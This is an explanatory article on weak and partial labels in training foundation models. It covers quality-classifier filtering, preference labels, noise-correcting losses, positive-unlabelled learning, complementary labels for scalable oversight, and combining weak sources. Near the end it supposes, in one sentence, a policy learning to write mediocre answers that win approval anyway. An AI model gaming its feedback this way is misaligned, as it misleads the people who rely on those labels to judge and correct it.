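# Partial labels and weak supervision in training foundation models, and the theory of learning from them

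## What a label is in training a foundation model

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train on a broad body of data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known ones are language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training a language model takes trillions of tokens, more than any workforce could read and mark. Developers still rely on judgements at nearly every stage, such as whether a web page is worth learning from, which of two answers is better, or whether a program passes its tests. A label is any such judgement, about a piece of data or a model's answer, that somebody records and uses in training. The annotator is whoever or whatever gives the label, such as a person or another model.

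Labels can be scarce, incomplete or wrong. Researchers have trained classifiers on partly labelled data since the 1960s. Weak supervision means training on cheap labels that are known to be wrong some of the time. Label-efficient learning theory covers how few and how weak the labels can be while learning still succeeds. How far it applies to foundation models depends on what developers record, which differs a good deal between stages of training.

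### Where judgements enter

Developers rarely publish the data they train their models on, or how they judged it. Two open releases are exceptions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents models of 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) from the Allen Institute for AI. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) covers six models of up to 375 billion parameters from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

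Work starts with the corpus, the text on which the model will train. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that leading developers already spend a great deal of human effort on filtering and annotating their corpora. Very little of that effort can go into reading documents one by one. The Olmo team trained a quality classifier, a small model that learns from a small labelled set and then scores every document in a corpus, and ran it over its whole pool of 8 trillion tokens of web text. The K2 team scored 7.75 billion web documents with three such classifiers. In both projects, models rather than people judged the individual web documents. The Olmo team used its own judgement to choose the classifier's training examples, picking whole collections of text as examples of good writing and a sample of web pages as examples of the rest. The recorded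 label is a score or a rank. In Olmo 3 it places each document in one of 20 quality tiers within its topic; documents near the bottom are dropped, and those at the top may appear up to seven times in the final mix.

A score of this kind reflects an opinion about what is worth learning from. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, finds no agreed definition of data quality, and researchers differ on whether it includes diversity. People also judge types of document when they cannot judge every document. For Olmo 3's academic PDFs, human annotators helped identify types of document not meant for the public, such as bank statements. Two language models then classified the individual documents, and rules based on those classifications removed 4.9% of about 156 million.

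Pre-training comes next, and in it the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) writes the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives a text $s$ of $k$ tokens as $p_\theta(s)=\prod_{t=1}^{k}p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{<t})$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make $-\log p_\theta(s)$ small on average. The token that comes next in the text serves as the right answer, so nobody judges anything at this stage.

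The K2 team calls each token "a label for the context before it". In this sense, the entire corpus is labelled, and a line such as 2+2=5 contains one mislabelled token among many correct ones. The team uses this view to justify leaving most of its roughly 10 trillion tokens of model-written text unchecked. It did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the code. This usage is coherent, but "label" can also mean a recorded judgement. The next token records only what a person or model wrote, not whether writing it was right, so next-token training adds no labels in this second sense. Neither does mid-training, a shorter stage with the same objective on more carefully chosen text.

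Developers then fine-tune the model on examples that each pair a prompt with an answer to imitate. In the older form of this stage, people write the answers, which Liu and colleagues describe as expensive and slow at scale. Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons in writing before it answers, was trained on about 2.27 million examples with answers written by other models, chiefly QwQ-32B. Many questions recur up to 16 times with different answers, so there are considerably fewer distinct prompts. Including an answer implicitly labels it as worth imitating, but only some answers were explicitly checked for correctness. For instance, the Olmo team kept programming answers that passed tests written by another model, GPT-4.1. The K2 team first trained on all its examples, right or wrong, and replayed only the correct ones at the end.

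The last stage is fine-tuning on judgements of the model's own answers. At this stage researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to answers, and training raises the probability of answers that an annotator judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers usually use those choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

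Current practice is somewhat different. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think on 200,000 preference pairs that no person compared. For each prompt, they took one answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a related 0.6-billion-parameter model, and labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. Neither answer came from Olmo. Olmo's own answers were judged only afterwards, on roughly 100,000 prompts, with language models grading whatever programs could not check. The largest K2-Horizon model trained in a similar way on 7,500 reasoning problems, 5,600 office tasks, and 15,000 prompts about following instructions and admitting ignorance, along with search and tool-use tasks.

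Token counts show roughly how small these later stages are. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives them for two open models. SmolLM3's developers used 8 trillion tokens in pre-training, 3.2 trillion in mid-training and 37.5 billion afterwards, which is about 0.3% of the total. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the counts are 5.93 trillion, 150 billion and 45 billion, so the final share is about 0.7%. The share may be growing. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 330 billion tokens of example answers after about 17 trillion earlier tokens, which makes the share close to 2%. These figures count the text that labels apply to, and there are far fewer labels than tokens. By the end of K2-Horizon's training on office tasks, a single score covered about 36,000 tokens of work.

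### Partial, weak and missing labels

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models' answers. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. An annotator could have labelled the same prompt in several other ways, each of which would have left something different undetermined.

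| Label | What the annotator records | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer key | A verdict on every possible answer | Nothing |
| One acceptable answer | "Cyril Ramaphosa" | Whether other wordings, or a longer answer, are as good or better |
| Choice between two answers | GPT-4's answer beats Flan-T5-XXL's | Whether either answer is right, and how good each is |
| Thumbs-up | Approval of the one answer on the screen | All answers not on the screen, and what the user liked about this one |
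| Pass-or-fail result | The answer contains "Ramaphosa": pass | Everything that the check does not test |

Every entry below the first row is a partial label, which narrows down the right judgement without fixing it. The clearest example is the choice between two answers. Liu and colleagues point out that, under the usual statistical model of such choices, the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' hidden scores. Scores of 1 and 3 give the same probability as scores of 101 and 103, so no number of comparisons could reveal whether both answers were excellent or both poor. A thumbs-up is partial in a different way, because it is bandit feedback, meaning feedback only on the answer that the model gave.

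A weak label comes from a cheap source that is known to be wrong some of the time. The pass-or-fail check in the table would pass the false sentence "Ramaphosa has never been president", and a hurried user may approve a wrong answer because it sounds confident. Weakness and partiality are separate defects, though a careless thumbs-up has both. A careful expert's choice between two answers is partial but may well be correct, while a quality classifier's score may be false even though it looks complete.

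Many labels are missing altogether, because most users click nothing and nobody compares most pairs of answers. A set of labels that covers only part of the data can also be called partial, even if each label in it is complete and correct. What a missing label means depends on why it is missing. It carries no information if a coin toss decided which users to ask, but quite a lot if only annoyed users click.

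### The standard supervised setting

Textbook learning theory assumes a much simpler situation. Examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ come independently from one fixed distribution $D$. Each example has a single correct label, which the annotator records. The learner's actions affect neither which examples arrive nor their labels. The learner picks one rule $h$ from a class $H$ of candidate rules, and the error of $h$ is the probability that it gives the wrong label on a fresh example from $D$.

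Suppose that $H$ is finite and that one rule in it never errs. Let the learner pick any rule that agrees with all $n$ labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$ its error is then at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

A rule with error above $\varepsilon$ agrees with one random label with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and with $n$ independent labels with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. At most $|H|$ rules have error this high, so the chance that any of them agrees with all $n$ labels is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives the bound.

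Suppose a team wants a rule for separating useful documents from useless ones, with an error of at most 5% and 99% confidence. Its candidate rules are built from 20 yes-or-no settings, so there are $2^{20}$, or about a million. The natural logarithms of the number of rules and of 1/0.01 are about 13.9 and 4.6, and dividing their sum by 0.05 shows that 370 labels are enough. Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only about 14 labels, whereas halving the permitted error doubles the total. The result doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so 370 labels would be enough for a million documents or a billion. Theorists call the number of labels needed for a given error and confidence the label complexity, and 370 is an upper bound on it here.

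That proof uses each assumption differently. Independence allows the multiplication that produces $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The fixed distribution guarantees that a rule which did well on the labelled examples will do well on later ones. Because every label is correct, the learner never throws out the perfect rule. The learner's behaviour must also not influence which examples get labels, because otherwise a bad rule might survive if nobody labelled the examples that expose it.

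### The argument for label-efficient theory

Training a foundation model looks rather unlike this setting, and the contrast gives rise to an argument that runs as follows.

Premise 1: Labels cover only a small part of the data on which a foundation model trains.

Premise 2: Each label carries only part of what the developers want to know.

Premise 3: The model's own outputs help to decide which labels developers collect.

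Premise 4: Those outputs also alter later labels and later training data.

Conclusion: The standard supervised setting is not enough to explain or guide the training of foundation models, and developers need label-efficient learning theory.

Premise 1 draws on token shares like those above. One of AISI's open problems assumes the same scarcity of labels. An agent acts in a world whose true state it cannot observe, and receives at most "very sparse labels" such as comparisons and occasional scores. The problem is to determine when the agent could ever infer what people care about from these labels, and how many it would need.

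Premise 2 is based on what Liu and colleagues call partial observation, meaning that human feedback partly reveals an underlying utility that nobody records directly. Pass-or-fail results pose a further problem. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) points out that an untrained policy succeeds in only a small fraction of its early attempts, so a signal given only for success is rare when the model has most to learn. Written feedback gives more information per attempt. In K2-Horizon's method, the model attempts each task several times and learns from the differences between the scores, and the team discards any group of attempts whose scores are all equal.

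Premise 3 holds in a simple form for any comparison between answers that a model generated, because annotators can judge only the answers they are shown. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed collection of preferences, from online RLHF, in which developers collect more preferences adaptively during training. The labels depend more on the model in online RLHF, because each round is shaped by the current policy. The choice of tasks can also depend on the model. The K2 team ran its starting model eight times on each candidate reasoning problem, dropped the problems that the model solved seven or eight times, and selected the hardest 7,500 of the rest.

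Under Premise 4, a model influences more than the choice of what to label. A feedback loop is a process in which a model's outputs change the labels, people or data that train it or its successors. AISI observes that in reinforcement learning the distribution of data shifts as the policy improves, and that fine-tuned models increasingly choose their own training data, for example through self-play. Models also write training data for later models, as when two earlier models wrote more than 1.2 trillion tokens of mathematical solutions for K2-Horizon's pre-training. People who use a model may also come to write and judge differently.

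The bound assumes that the annotator records one correct label for each example, which premise 2 contradicts. It also assumes that the examples are independent, that their distribution stays fixed and that the learner does not affect the labels, which premises 3 and 4 contradict. Losing the bound matters because developers have few labels (premise 1) and need to use them well. On this reasoning, a count such as the 370 labels above guarantees nothing for a foundation model, and developers need a theory based on the labels they actually have.

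## Learning from noisy, missing and ambiguous labels

Theorists worked out much of how imperfect labels affect learning before foundation models existed. To correct for these labels, they describe how a true label turns into the recorded one, then use that description to estimate, from recorded labels alone, how often a prediction rule would get the true labels wrong. If the description is wrong, the estimate is too, and collecting more labels doesn't fix it.

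### Random flips

The simplest model of weak labels, introduced by Angluin and Laird, starts with correctly labeled examples and randomly changes each label with the same probability, independently of the others. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) dates this model to 1988 and classes it as benign because the noise affects all examples in the same way. In adversarial models, an opponent chooses where the errors occur.

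Let the labels be $+1$ and $-1$, and let $r$, the flip rate, be the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the true one. A loss $\ell(t,y)$ is a number for how badly a prediction $t$ fits a label $y$. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, look for a replacement loss $\tilde\ell$ whose average over the random flips equals the loss against the true label. An item with true label $y$ gets the record $y$ with probability $1-r$ and $-y$ with probability $r$, so the replacement has to satisfy

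$$(1-r)\,\tilde\ell(t,y)+r\,\tilde\ell(t,-y)=\ell(t,y),$$

and the same equation with $y$ and $-y$ exchanged. Solving the two equations gives

$$\tilde\ell(t,y)=\frac{(1-r)\,\ell(t,y)-r\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-2r}.$$

At a flip rate of 0.3, a prediction that agrees with the recorded label gets a loss of −0.75, and one that disagrees gets 1.75. A correct prediction agrees with the recorded label 70% of the time, so its average loss is 0.7 × (−0.75) + 0.3 × 1.75 = 0. A wrong prediction agrees only 30% of the time, so its average loss is 0.7 × 1.75 + 0.3 × (−0.75) = 1. These averages equal the zero-one loss on the true labels, even though the individual losses don't.

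Correcting the loss makes it more variable. At a flip rate of $r = 0.3$, the ordinary loss varies over a range of width 1 and the corrected loss over a range of width $1/(1-2r) = 2.5$. The usual bound on the random error of an average grows in proportion to this range and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping the same precision takes $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as many labels. This factor is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 0.1, 6.25 at 0.3 and 100 at 0.45. The error bound of Natarajan and colleagues also contains $1/(1-2r)$. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* derives the squared factor differently, up to logarithmic terms, for a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels. If the constants stayed the same, the 370 labels of the earlier example would become about 2,300 at a flip rate of 0.3.

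By this arithmetic, it is better to label more items once than to label each item three times, as long as new items are free. Taking the majority verdict of three annotators cuts the flip rate from 0.3 to 0.216, which lowers the factor from 6.25 to about 3.1. But each verdict requires three labels, so the total is about 9.3 times the number needed with clean labels, rather than 6.25 times.

When both kinds of labelling error occur at the same rate $r$, a rule's disagreement with the recorded labels is $r+(1-2r)$ times its true error. The best rule on noisy labels is then also the best on clean ones, and the correction matters only for estimating how good it is. Unequal rates cause more trouble. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of faulty programs but never reports a fault in a sound one. A program with a 70% chance of being faulty is labelled "faulty" only 42% of the time, so a rule that fits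 the raw labels passes it, and reports a fault only when the true chance is above 83%. Natarajan and colleagues generalise the corrected loss to two flip rates, and it works as long as their sum is below 1. They prove that a simpler method, weighting the two kinds of mistake differently, also works. In this example, a missed fault would count 0.7 and a false alarm 0.3. On artificial data, their methods classified more than 88% of items correctly with 40% of the labels corrupted.

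All of this assumes that the flip rates are known. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck in practice, since most methods either take the rates as given or need clean labels, repeated labels or further assumptions to estimate them. Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates that worked best on held-out data. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates them from the noisy labels themselves. Items that are certainly negative get a positive label at the false positive rate, and no item can have a lower chance of a positive label. The method therefore estimates this chance for every item and takes the minimum as the false positive rate. It needs a few items whose true label is certain, and one badly estimated item can distort the result.

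Noise is harder to correct for when the chance of a flip depends on the item. Suppose annotators approve every confident falsehood and judge everything else correctly, and confident falsehoods make up 10% of the answers. The average flip rate is then 10%. A perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the recorded labels, while a rule that copies the annotators' mistakes disagrees with none. Correcting with $r=0.1$ gives estimated errors of 0 and −12.5%, so the copy looks better than the perfect rule. A language model that labels data for another model may well make errors like this, on the items that are hard for it. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes the correction for this case, but it needs the flip probabilities of each item, which developers are unlikely to have.

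A learner can ignore the noise altogether under a milder condition. *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) shows that training on enough raw labels succeeds if, on every item, the right label is more probable than each wrong one by some fixed margin. The result assumes that a perfect rule is among the candidates. With many classes, the right label doesn't need a majority. Annotators could be right 40% of the time, so long as no single wrong class gets more than, say, 30%. With two classes, every item's flip rate must stay clearly below one half, and the confident falsehoods violate this condition.

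### Known positives and an unlabelled pool

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a binary classifier from known positives and a pool of unlabelled items. Developers who filter web text often face this problem because they have a collection of good pages and a crawl that nobody has judged.

Treating the whole pool as negative amounts to flipping the label of every positive in it. The alternative starts from what the pool contains. Let $\pi$ be the share of positives in it, and write $\mathbb{E}_+$, $\mathbb{E}_-$ and $\mathbb{E}_U$ for averages over positives, negatives and the pool. The average loss of a rule $f$ is

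$$R(f)=\pi\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(f(x),+1)]+(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_-[\ell(f(x),-1)].$$

Nobody has any labelled negatives with which to compute the last term. But the pool is a mixture of positives and negatives, so

$$\mathbb{E}_U[\ell(f(x),-1)]=\pi\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(f(x),-1)]+(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_-[\ell(f(x),-1)].$$

Solving for the missing term and substituting it gives

$$R(f)=\pi\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(f(x),+1)-\ell(f(x),-1)]+\mathbb{E}_U[\ell(f(x),-1)].$$

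Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, credit this estimator to du Plessis and colleagues and describe it as the basis of many later methods. Suppose 20% of the pages in a pool are good, and a filter accepts 90% of the known good pages and 25% of the pool. The filter misses 10% of the good pages, which is 2% of the pool. The good pages it accepts make up 18% of the pool, so the other 7% it accepts must be bad. Adding the 2% and the 7% gives an error rate of 9%, without anyone having to label bad pages.

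The calculation depends on $\pi$. If the team had believed that 30% of the pool was good, the same filter would have appeared to err on 1% of pages. Wang, Wu and colleagues regard the need for $\pi$ as intrinsic to the problem, though it can be estimated and is known in some applications.

A second requirement is that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. Suppose good pages make up 20% of the pool, half of them encyclopaedia articles and half helpful forum posts, but every known positive is an encyclopaedia article. A filter that accepts only encyclopaedia articles accepts all the known positives and 10% of the pool, so the formula gives it an error of 0.1 − 0.2 = −10%. Its true error is 10%, because it rejects every good forum post. A perfect filter accepts both kinds, and the formula correctly gives it an error of zero. The learner therefore chooses the narrower filter,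 and a larger sample of encyclopaedia articles would only make this more certain. Wang, Wu and colleagues list a family of methods that model how the known positives were selected. These methods need information about the selection that the labels don't contain.

The pool must also be representative, a condition that is easy to break by accident. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pages are good, and annotators find 100 of them and move them to a separate folder. The remaining pool has 100 good pages out of 900, so the share has fallen from 20% to 11%, but the formula still uses 20%. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that many published comparisons had made this mistake, and that methods did worse as the number of known positives grew. They fix this by putting the known positives back into the pool when computing its average.

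They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they regrouped into positives and negatives. The basic method's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 85.9% in one grouping and from 66.2% to 77.2% in another, but Dist-PU, a more elaborate method, got slightly worse in the second grouping. None of the 17 methods was best everywhere, and some of the early, simple ones did well.

Missing negatives also make it harder to choose a method's settings. Many earlier studies chose them on a validation set that included negatives, which real users of positive-unlabelled learning don't have. A method called Holistic-PU reached 81.8% on CIFAR-10 with settings chosen using the true labels, but 50.2%, no better than guessing, with settings chosen using only positives and unlabelled items. Most of the other methods lost a few points at most.

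### Candidate sets

An annotator sorting documents by language might write "Danish or Norwegian". This label is a candidate set, a list of classes of which exactly one is right. A reference answer, by contrast, gives one member of a larger set of acceptable answers and leaves the rest unlisted.

The natural way to learn is to look for a rule whose prediction always lies in the candidate set. This works if no wrong class always accompanies the right one. If annotators write "Danish or Norwegian" for every Danish document, a rule that calls Danish documents Norwegian never contradicts a label, however many labels there are. Cour and colleagues formalized this condition with the ambiguity degree, the highest probability, over all items and wrong classes, that the wrong class appears in the set. They, and later Liu and Dietterich, proved that learning is possible when this number is small enough.

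The proof for a finite number of candidate rules is a small change to the one for perfect labels. Let $a$ be the ambiguity degree. Whenever a rule makes a mistake, the set excludes its prediction with probability at least $1-a$. A rule with error above $\varepsilon$ therefore survives one random label with probability below $1-(1-a)\varepsilon$, and the same steps as before lead to

$$n\ge\frac{1}{(1-a)\,\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

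If Norwegian appears in 60% of the sets for Danish documents, and no other confusion is more common, the 370 labels of the earlier example become about 920. As $a$ approaches 1, the number grows without limit.

The sets may also be wrong. To allow for this, Wang, Ning and Roth replace the ambiguity condition with a requirement that, for every item, the right class is more likely to appear in the set than any particular wrong class, by a fixed margin. If 80% of the sets for Danish documents contain Danish and 60% contain Norwegian, the margin is 0.2 and learning still succeeds. It takes more labels, though, because a single contradiction no longer eliminates a rule, and the learner has to compare how often different rules contradict the labels. Their general error bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of labels, whereas the bound for perfect labels shrinks as one over the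 number itself.

With large pre-trained models, the choice of method for candidate sets seems to matter less than this theory might suggest. *Tuning the Right Foundation Models is What you Need* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 such methods on 11 foundation models and 8 datasets. The methods performed similarly, and their performance stayed stable as the sets became more ambiguous. The choice of foundation model and the way it was adapted made more difference. A likely reason is that a pre-trained model already separates most of the classes, so it needs less information from the labels.

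### Labels that only rule an answer out

A complementary label names one wrong class and leaves every other class open, which makes it the least informative candidate set. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama propose using such labels when no single expert can answer the question (*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026). For example, a cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has.

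Their main use for these labels is to measure a model's accuracy without an answer key. Let each question have $K$ options, and let an expert exclude one of the $K-1$ wrong ones, each with equal probability. A correct prediction never matches the excluded option, while a wrong one matches it with probability $1/(K-1)$. If $A$ is the model's accuracy and $q$ is how often its prediction equals the excluded option, then

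$$q=\frac{1-A}{K-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A=1-(K-1)\,q.$$

With four options and a match on 10% of questions, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%.

Any random error in $q$ gets multiplied by $K-1$, so complementary labels are less precise than ordinary ones. Yin and colleagues calculate that matching the precision of $n$ ordinary labels takes $\left(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\right)n$ complementary ones, which is nearly four times as many in the example above. The factor is much larger for a weak model on a question with many options. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71.

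The formula also depends on how experts choose the option to exclude. If they always rule out the wrong option that the model is most likely to pick, all its mistakes might match the excluded options. Then $q$ would be 0.3 rather than 0.1, and the estimate would fall from 70% to 10%. If they rule out only absurd options, $q$ would be near zero and the model would seem almost perfect. To prevent this, Yin and colleagues assign each option to a specialist, pick one specialist at random for each question, and ask only whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" gives a full label and a "no" gives a complementary one.

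This protocol fixes how often each option comes up, but specialists can still make mistakes. Suppose each specialist fails to recognise one in ten cases in their own field, regardless of what the model answered. Some correct predictions will then match an excluded option, and the estimate for the 70% model drops to about 64%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to existing variants for noisy or biased complementary labels, but they did not build these into their own framework.

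They tested the estimator by hiding known answer keys and generating the complementary labels from them, so every exclusion was correct and no expert took part. They evaluated GPT-5-nano on a broad academic test (MMLU-Pro), medical licensing questions (MedQA) and difficult science questions (GPQA). The table gives the estimated accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs, with the estimated standard deviation of a single run. The combined estimate uses the ordinary labels plus $K-1$ times as many complementary labels, and weights the estimate from each type according to its precision.

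| Test | Options | Complete answer key | Ordinary labels | Same number of complementary labels | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0 | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7 | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5 | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |

Each test had 300 ordinary labels, except GPQA, which had 120. Complementary labels alone gave estimates close to the complete key on average, but with two to three times the spread. The combined estimate had the smallest spread on all three tests, but it wasn't always the closest to the complete key, and on GPQA it was further off than the estimate from ordinary labels alone. These results confirm the arithmetic more than they test the proposal, because the difficulty with real specialists is whether the answers they rule out are actually wrong.

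When there are many options, complementary labels alone can give an estimate of a model's accuracy that is too imprecise to be useful. In a trial on Japanese financial reports, a model assigned each report to one of 16 industries and was right about a fifth of the time. Complementary labels alone gave an estimate of 10.8% with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, even though there were 15 of them for every ordinary label.

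Yin and colleagues also used the estimated accuracy to guide two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, that search for good workflows. A workflow is a sequence of prompts and steps around a language model whose parameters stay fixed. The searches guided by complementary labels found workflows that beat hand-designed ones on three tests. The team tried two scores as guides: the raw share of questions on which the model avoided the excluded option, and the accuracy computed from that share. On GPQA, the workflow that ADAS found scored 47.2% with the raw share and 42.4% with the computed accuracy, while on a set of medical abstracts it scored 61.6% and 67.8%. They attribute such gaps to the larger variance of the computed accuracy. But one score is a straight-line function of the other, so both rank any set of workflows in the same order when calculated from the same labels. Chance differences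 between runs, or how the search program uses the size of a score, seem at least as likely to explain the gaps. The team also reported whichever score did better for each program, which somewhat favors the searches in the comparison with hand-designed workflows.

### Several weak sources

Flip rates are easier to estimate when several sources label the same items. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate observers' error rates without knowing any true answers. Data programming applies a similar idea to automatic sources. People write many labelling rules, such as keyword tests, and a label model estimates how accurate each rule is and merges their votes into one probable label per item.

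For two equally common classes and three sources, the estimate needs only a little algebra. Code the true label $Y$ and the sources' votes $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3$ as $+1$ or $-1$. Let source $i$ be right with probability $a_i$ on both classes, and let the sources make their mistakes independently. The average of $\lambda_iY$ is then $m_i=2a_i-1$. Nobody can observe it, because $Y$ is unknown. But the average product of two sources' votes is observable, and under these assumptions it equals $m_im_j$. Multiplying two of these products and dividing by the third leaves a single unknown:

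$$m_1^2=\frac{(m_1m_2)(m_1m_3)}{m_2m_3}.$$

Suppose the average products are 0.48 for sources 1 and 2, 0.42 for 1 and 3, and 0.56 for 2 and 3. Then $m_1^2=0.48\times0.42/0.56=0.36$, so $m_1$ is 0.6 and source 1 is right 80% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.42 by 0.6 gives $m_2=0.8$ and $m_3=0.7$, so sources 2 and 3 are right 90% and 85% of the time. This calculation uses no true labels. A majority vote of the three sources is right about 94% of the time, and the learner can also use the accuracies to decide how far to trust each vote. If source 2 votes yes and the other two vote no, "no" has a 72% chance of being right.

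Squaring loses the sign, so $m_1$ could also be −0.6. The same products would arise if every source were wrong as often as it now appears to be right. The usual solution is to assume that the sources are better than chance. Wang, Ning and Roth show that a much weaker assumption can suffice for two annotators with unknown error rates, namely that one is better than the other by a known margin. Reversing all the labels would make the better annotator the worse one, which would contradict this assumption.

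Shared mistakes are a much more serious problem. Suppose sources 1 and 2 are copies of the same program, which is right 70% of the time, and source 3 is independent and right 90% of the time. The copies always agree, so their average product is 1, and each has an average product of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 with source 3. The formula gives $m_1^2=1\times0.32/0.32=1$. Both copies appear perfect, and source 3, the best of the three, appears to be right only 66% of the time. A vote weighted by these accuracies would follow the copies.

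Three sources are too few to detect this, because the three observed products determine the three accuracies and leave nothing to check. Four sources give six products for four unknowns. Independence then implies, for instance, that the product for sources 1 and 2 times the product for 3 and 4 equals the product for 1 and 3 times the product for 2 and 4. A clear violation shows that some sources share mistakes. The check still fails if all the sources reproduce the same popular misconception and differ from it only at random, because their votes then satisfy every such equation. In that case, the method measures how well each source tracks the misconception. This is a real possibility for language models trained on much the same text.

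It also matters whether the learner knows who gave each label. Suppose two annotators each label half of the items, and one is right 80% of the time while the other, who has misread the instructions, is right 20% of the time. A learner who knows these accuracies can use both sets of labels by reversing the second annotator's. If the labels are pooled without names, they are right half the time and carry no information. Wang, Ning and Roth prove that labels from two sources, each good enough for learning on its own, can become useless when pooled in this way. Keeping the names avoids this loss, but the model then has more parameters to estimate.

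### When an indirect signal is enough

Wang, Ning and Roth treat all these labels as cases of a single problem. The learner never sees the true label $Y$, only a signal $O$ that depends on it, such as a flipped label, a candidate set or a vote. The learner has only partial prior knowledge of how $O$ depends on $Y$, so each possible true label corresponds to a family of probability distributions over signals, one for each possibility the learner can't rule out.

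Their condition, called separation, requires the families of any two labels to be at least a fixed distance apart for every item. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. If separation holds, a perfect rule is among the candidates, and the model is not too complex, a learner that fits enough observed signals as well as possible will find an accurate rule. Without separation, two labels can produce almost indistinguishable signals, and learning can be arbitrarily hard.

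One of their examples fits the thumbs-up button. It has three true labels but only two possible signals, whose probabilities depend on the label. Suppose poor answers get approval 10% of the time, middling answers 50% and good answers 90%. One click can't show which kind of answer received it, but a learner that knows these rates can recover all three grades by finding a rule that sorts answers into groups with those approval rates. If the learner knows only that middling answers get approval between 40% and 70% of the time, and good ones between 60% and 90%, the ranges overlap. A group of answers with 65% approval could then be either middling or good, and more clicks wouldn't show which.

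Separation determines whether a signal is sufficient, and a related measure estimates how useful it is. Ning (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Incidental Supervision*, counts how many complete labellings a set of partial labels rules out. Four events have six pairs, each with two possible orders, which makes 64 combinations. Labelling three pairs would leave 8 combinations if the pairs were unrelated, but only 3 remain in Ning's example because the events must form a consistent sequence in time. Because the first few labels rule out more than later ones do, annotators with a fixed budget can provide more information by labelling part of many examples than by labelling all of a few. Experiments that Ning reports on finding names in text support the general idea, since a measure built on this count correlated at 0.92 with how much partial, noisy and other indirect labels improved the results.

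The separation theorem addresses premise 2 of the argument for label-efficient theory, that each label carries only part of what developers want to know. It shows that such labels can be enough if developers know how the annotators behave. It does not address premises 3 and 4, because it keeps the textbook assumptions about the examples and also assumes that the relation between labels and signals does not change during training. For example, if the policy learns to write mediocre answers that win approval 90% of the time, a learner that still relies on the old approval rates will grade them as good.

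## Quality labels for pre-training text

Filtering web text is often a positive-unlabelled problem, but it mainly requires ranking the documents, which is easier than estimating an error rate. In classifier-based quality filtering, developers keep the documents that a quality classifier scores highest. The classifier's training labels come either from a trusted set, a collection of documents the developers consider good, or from a language model that grades a sample of web pages.

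### Two ways to build the filter

Trusted-set filtering goes back at least to GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell trusted text from raw web text, then randomly sampled web documents, favoring those with higher scores. Google's PaLM used Wikipedia and books as trusted text. DCLM, an open dataset from 2024, uses text that answers questions, taken from the Reddit forum ELI5 and from OpenHermes, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers.

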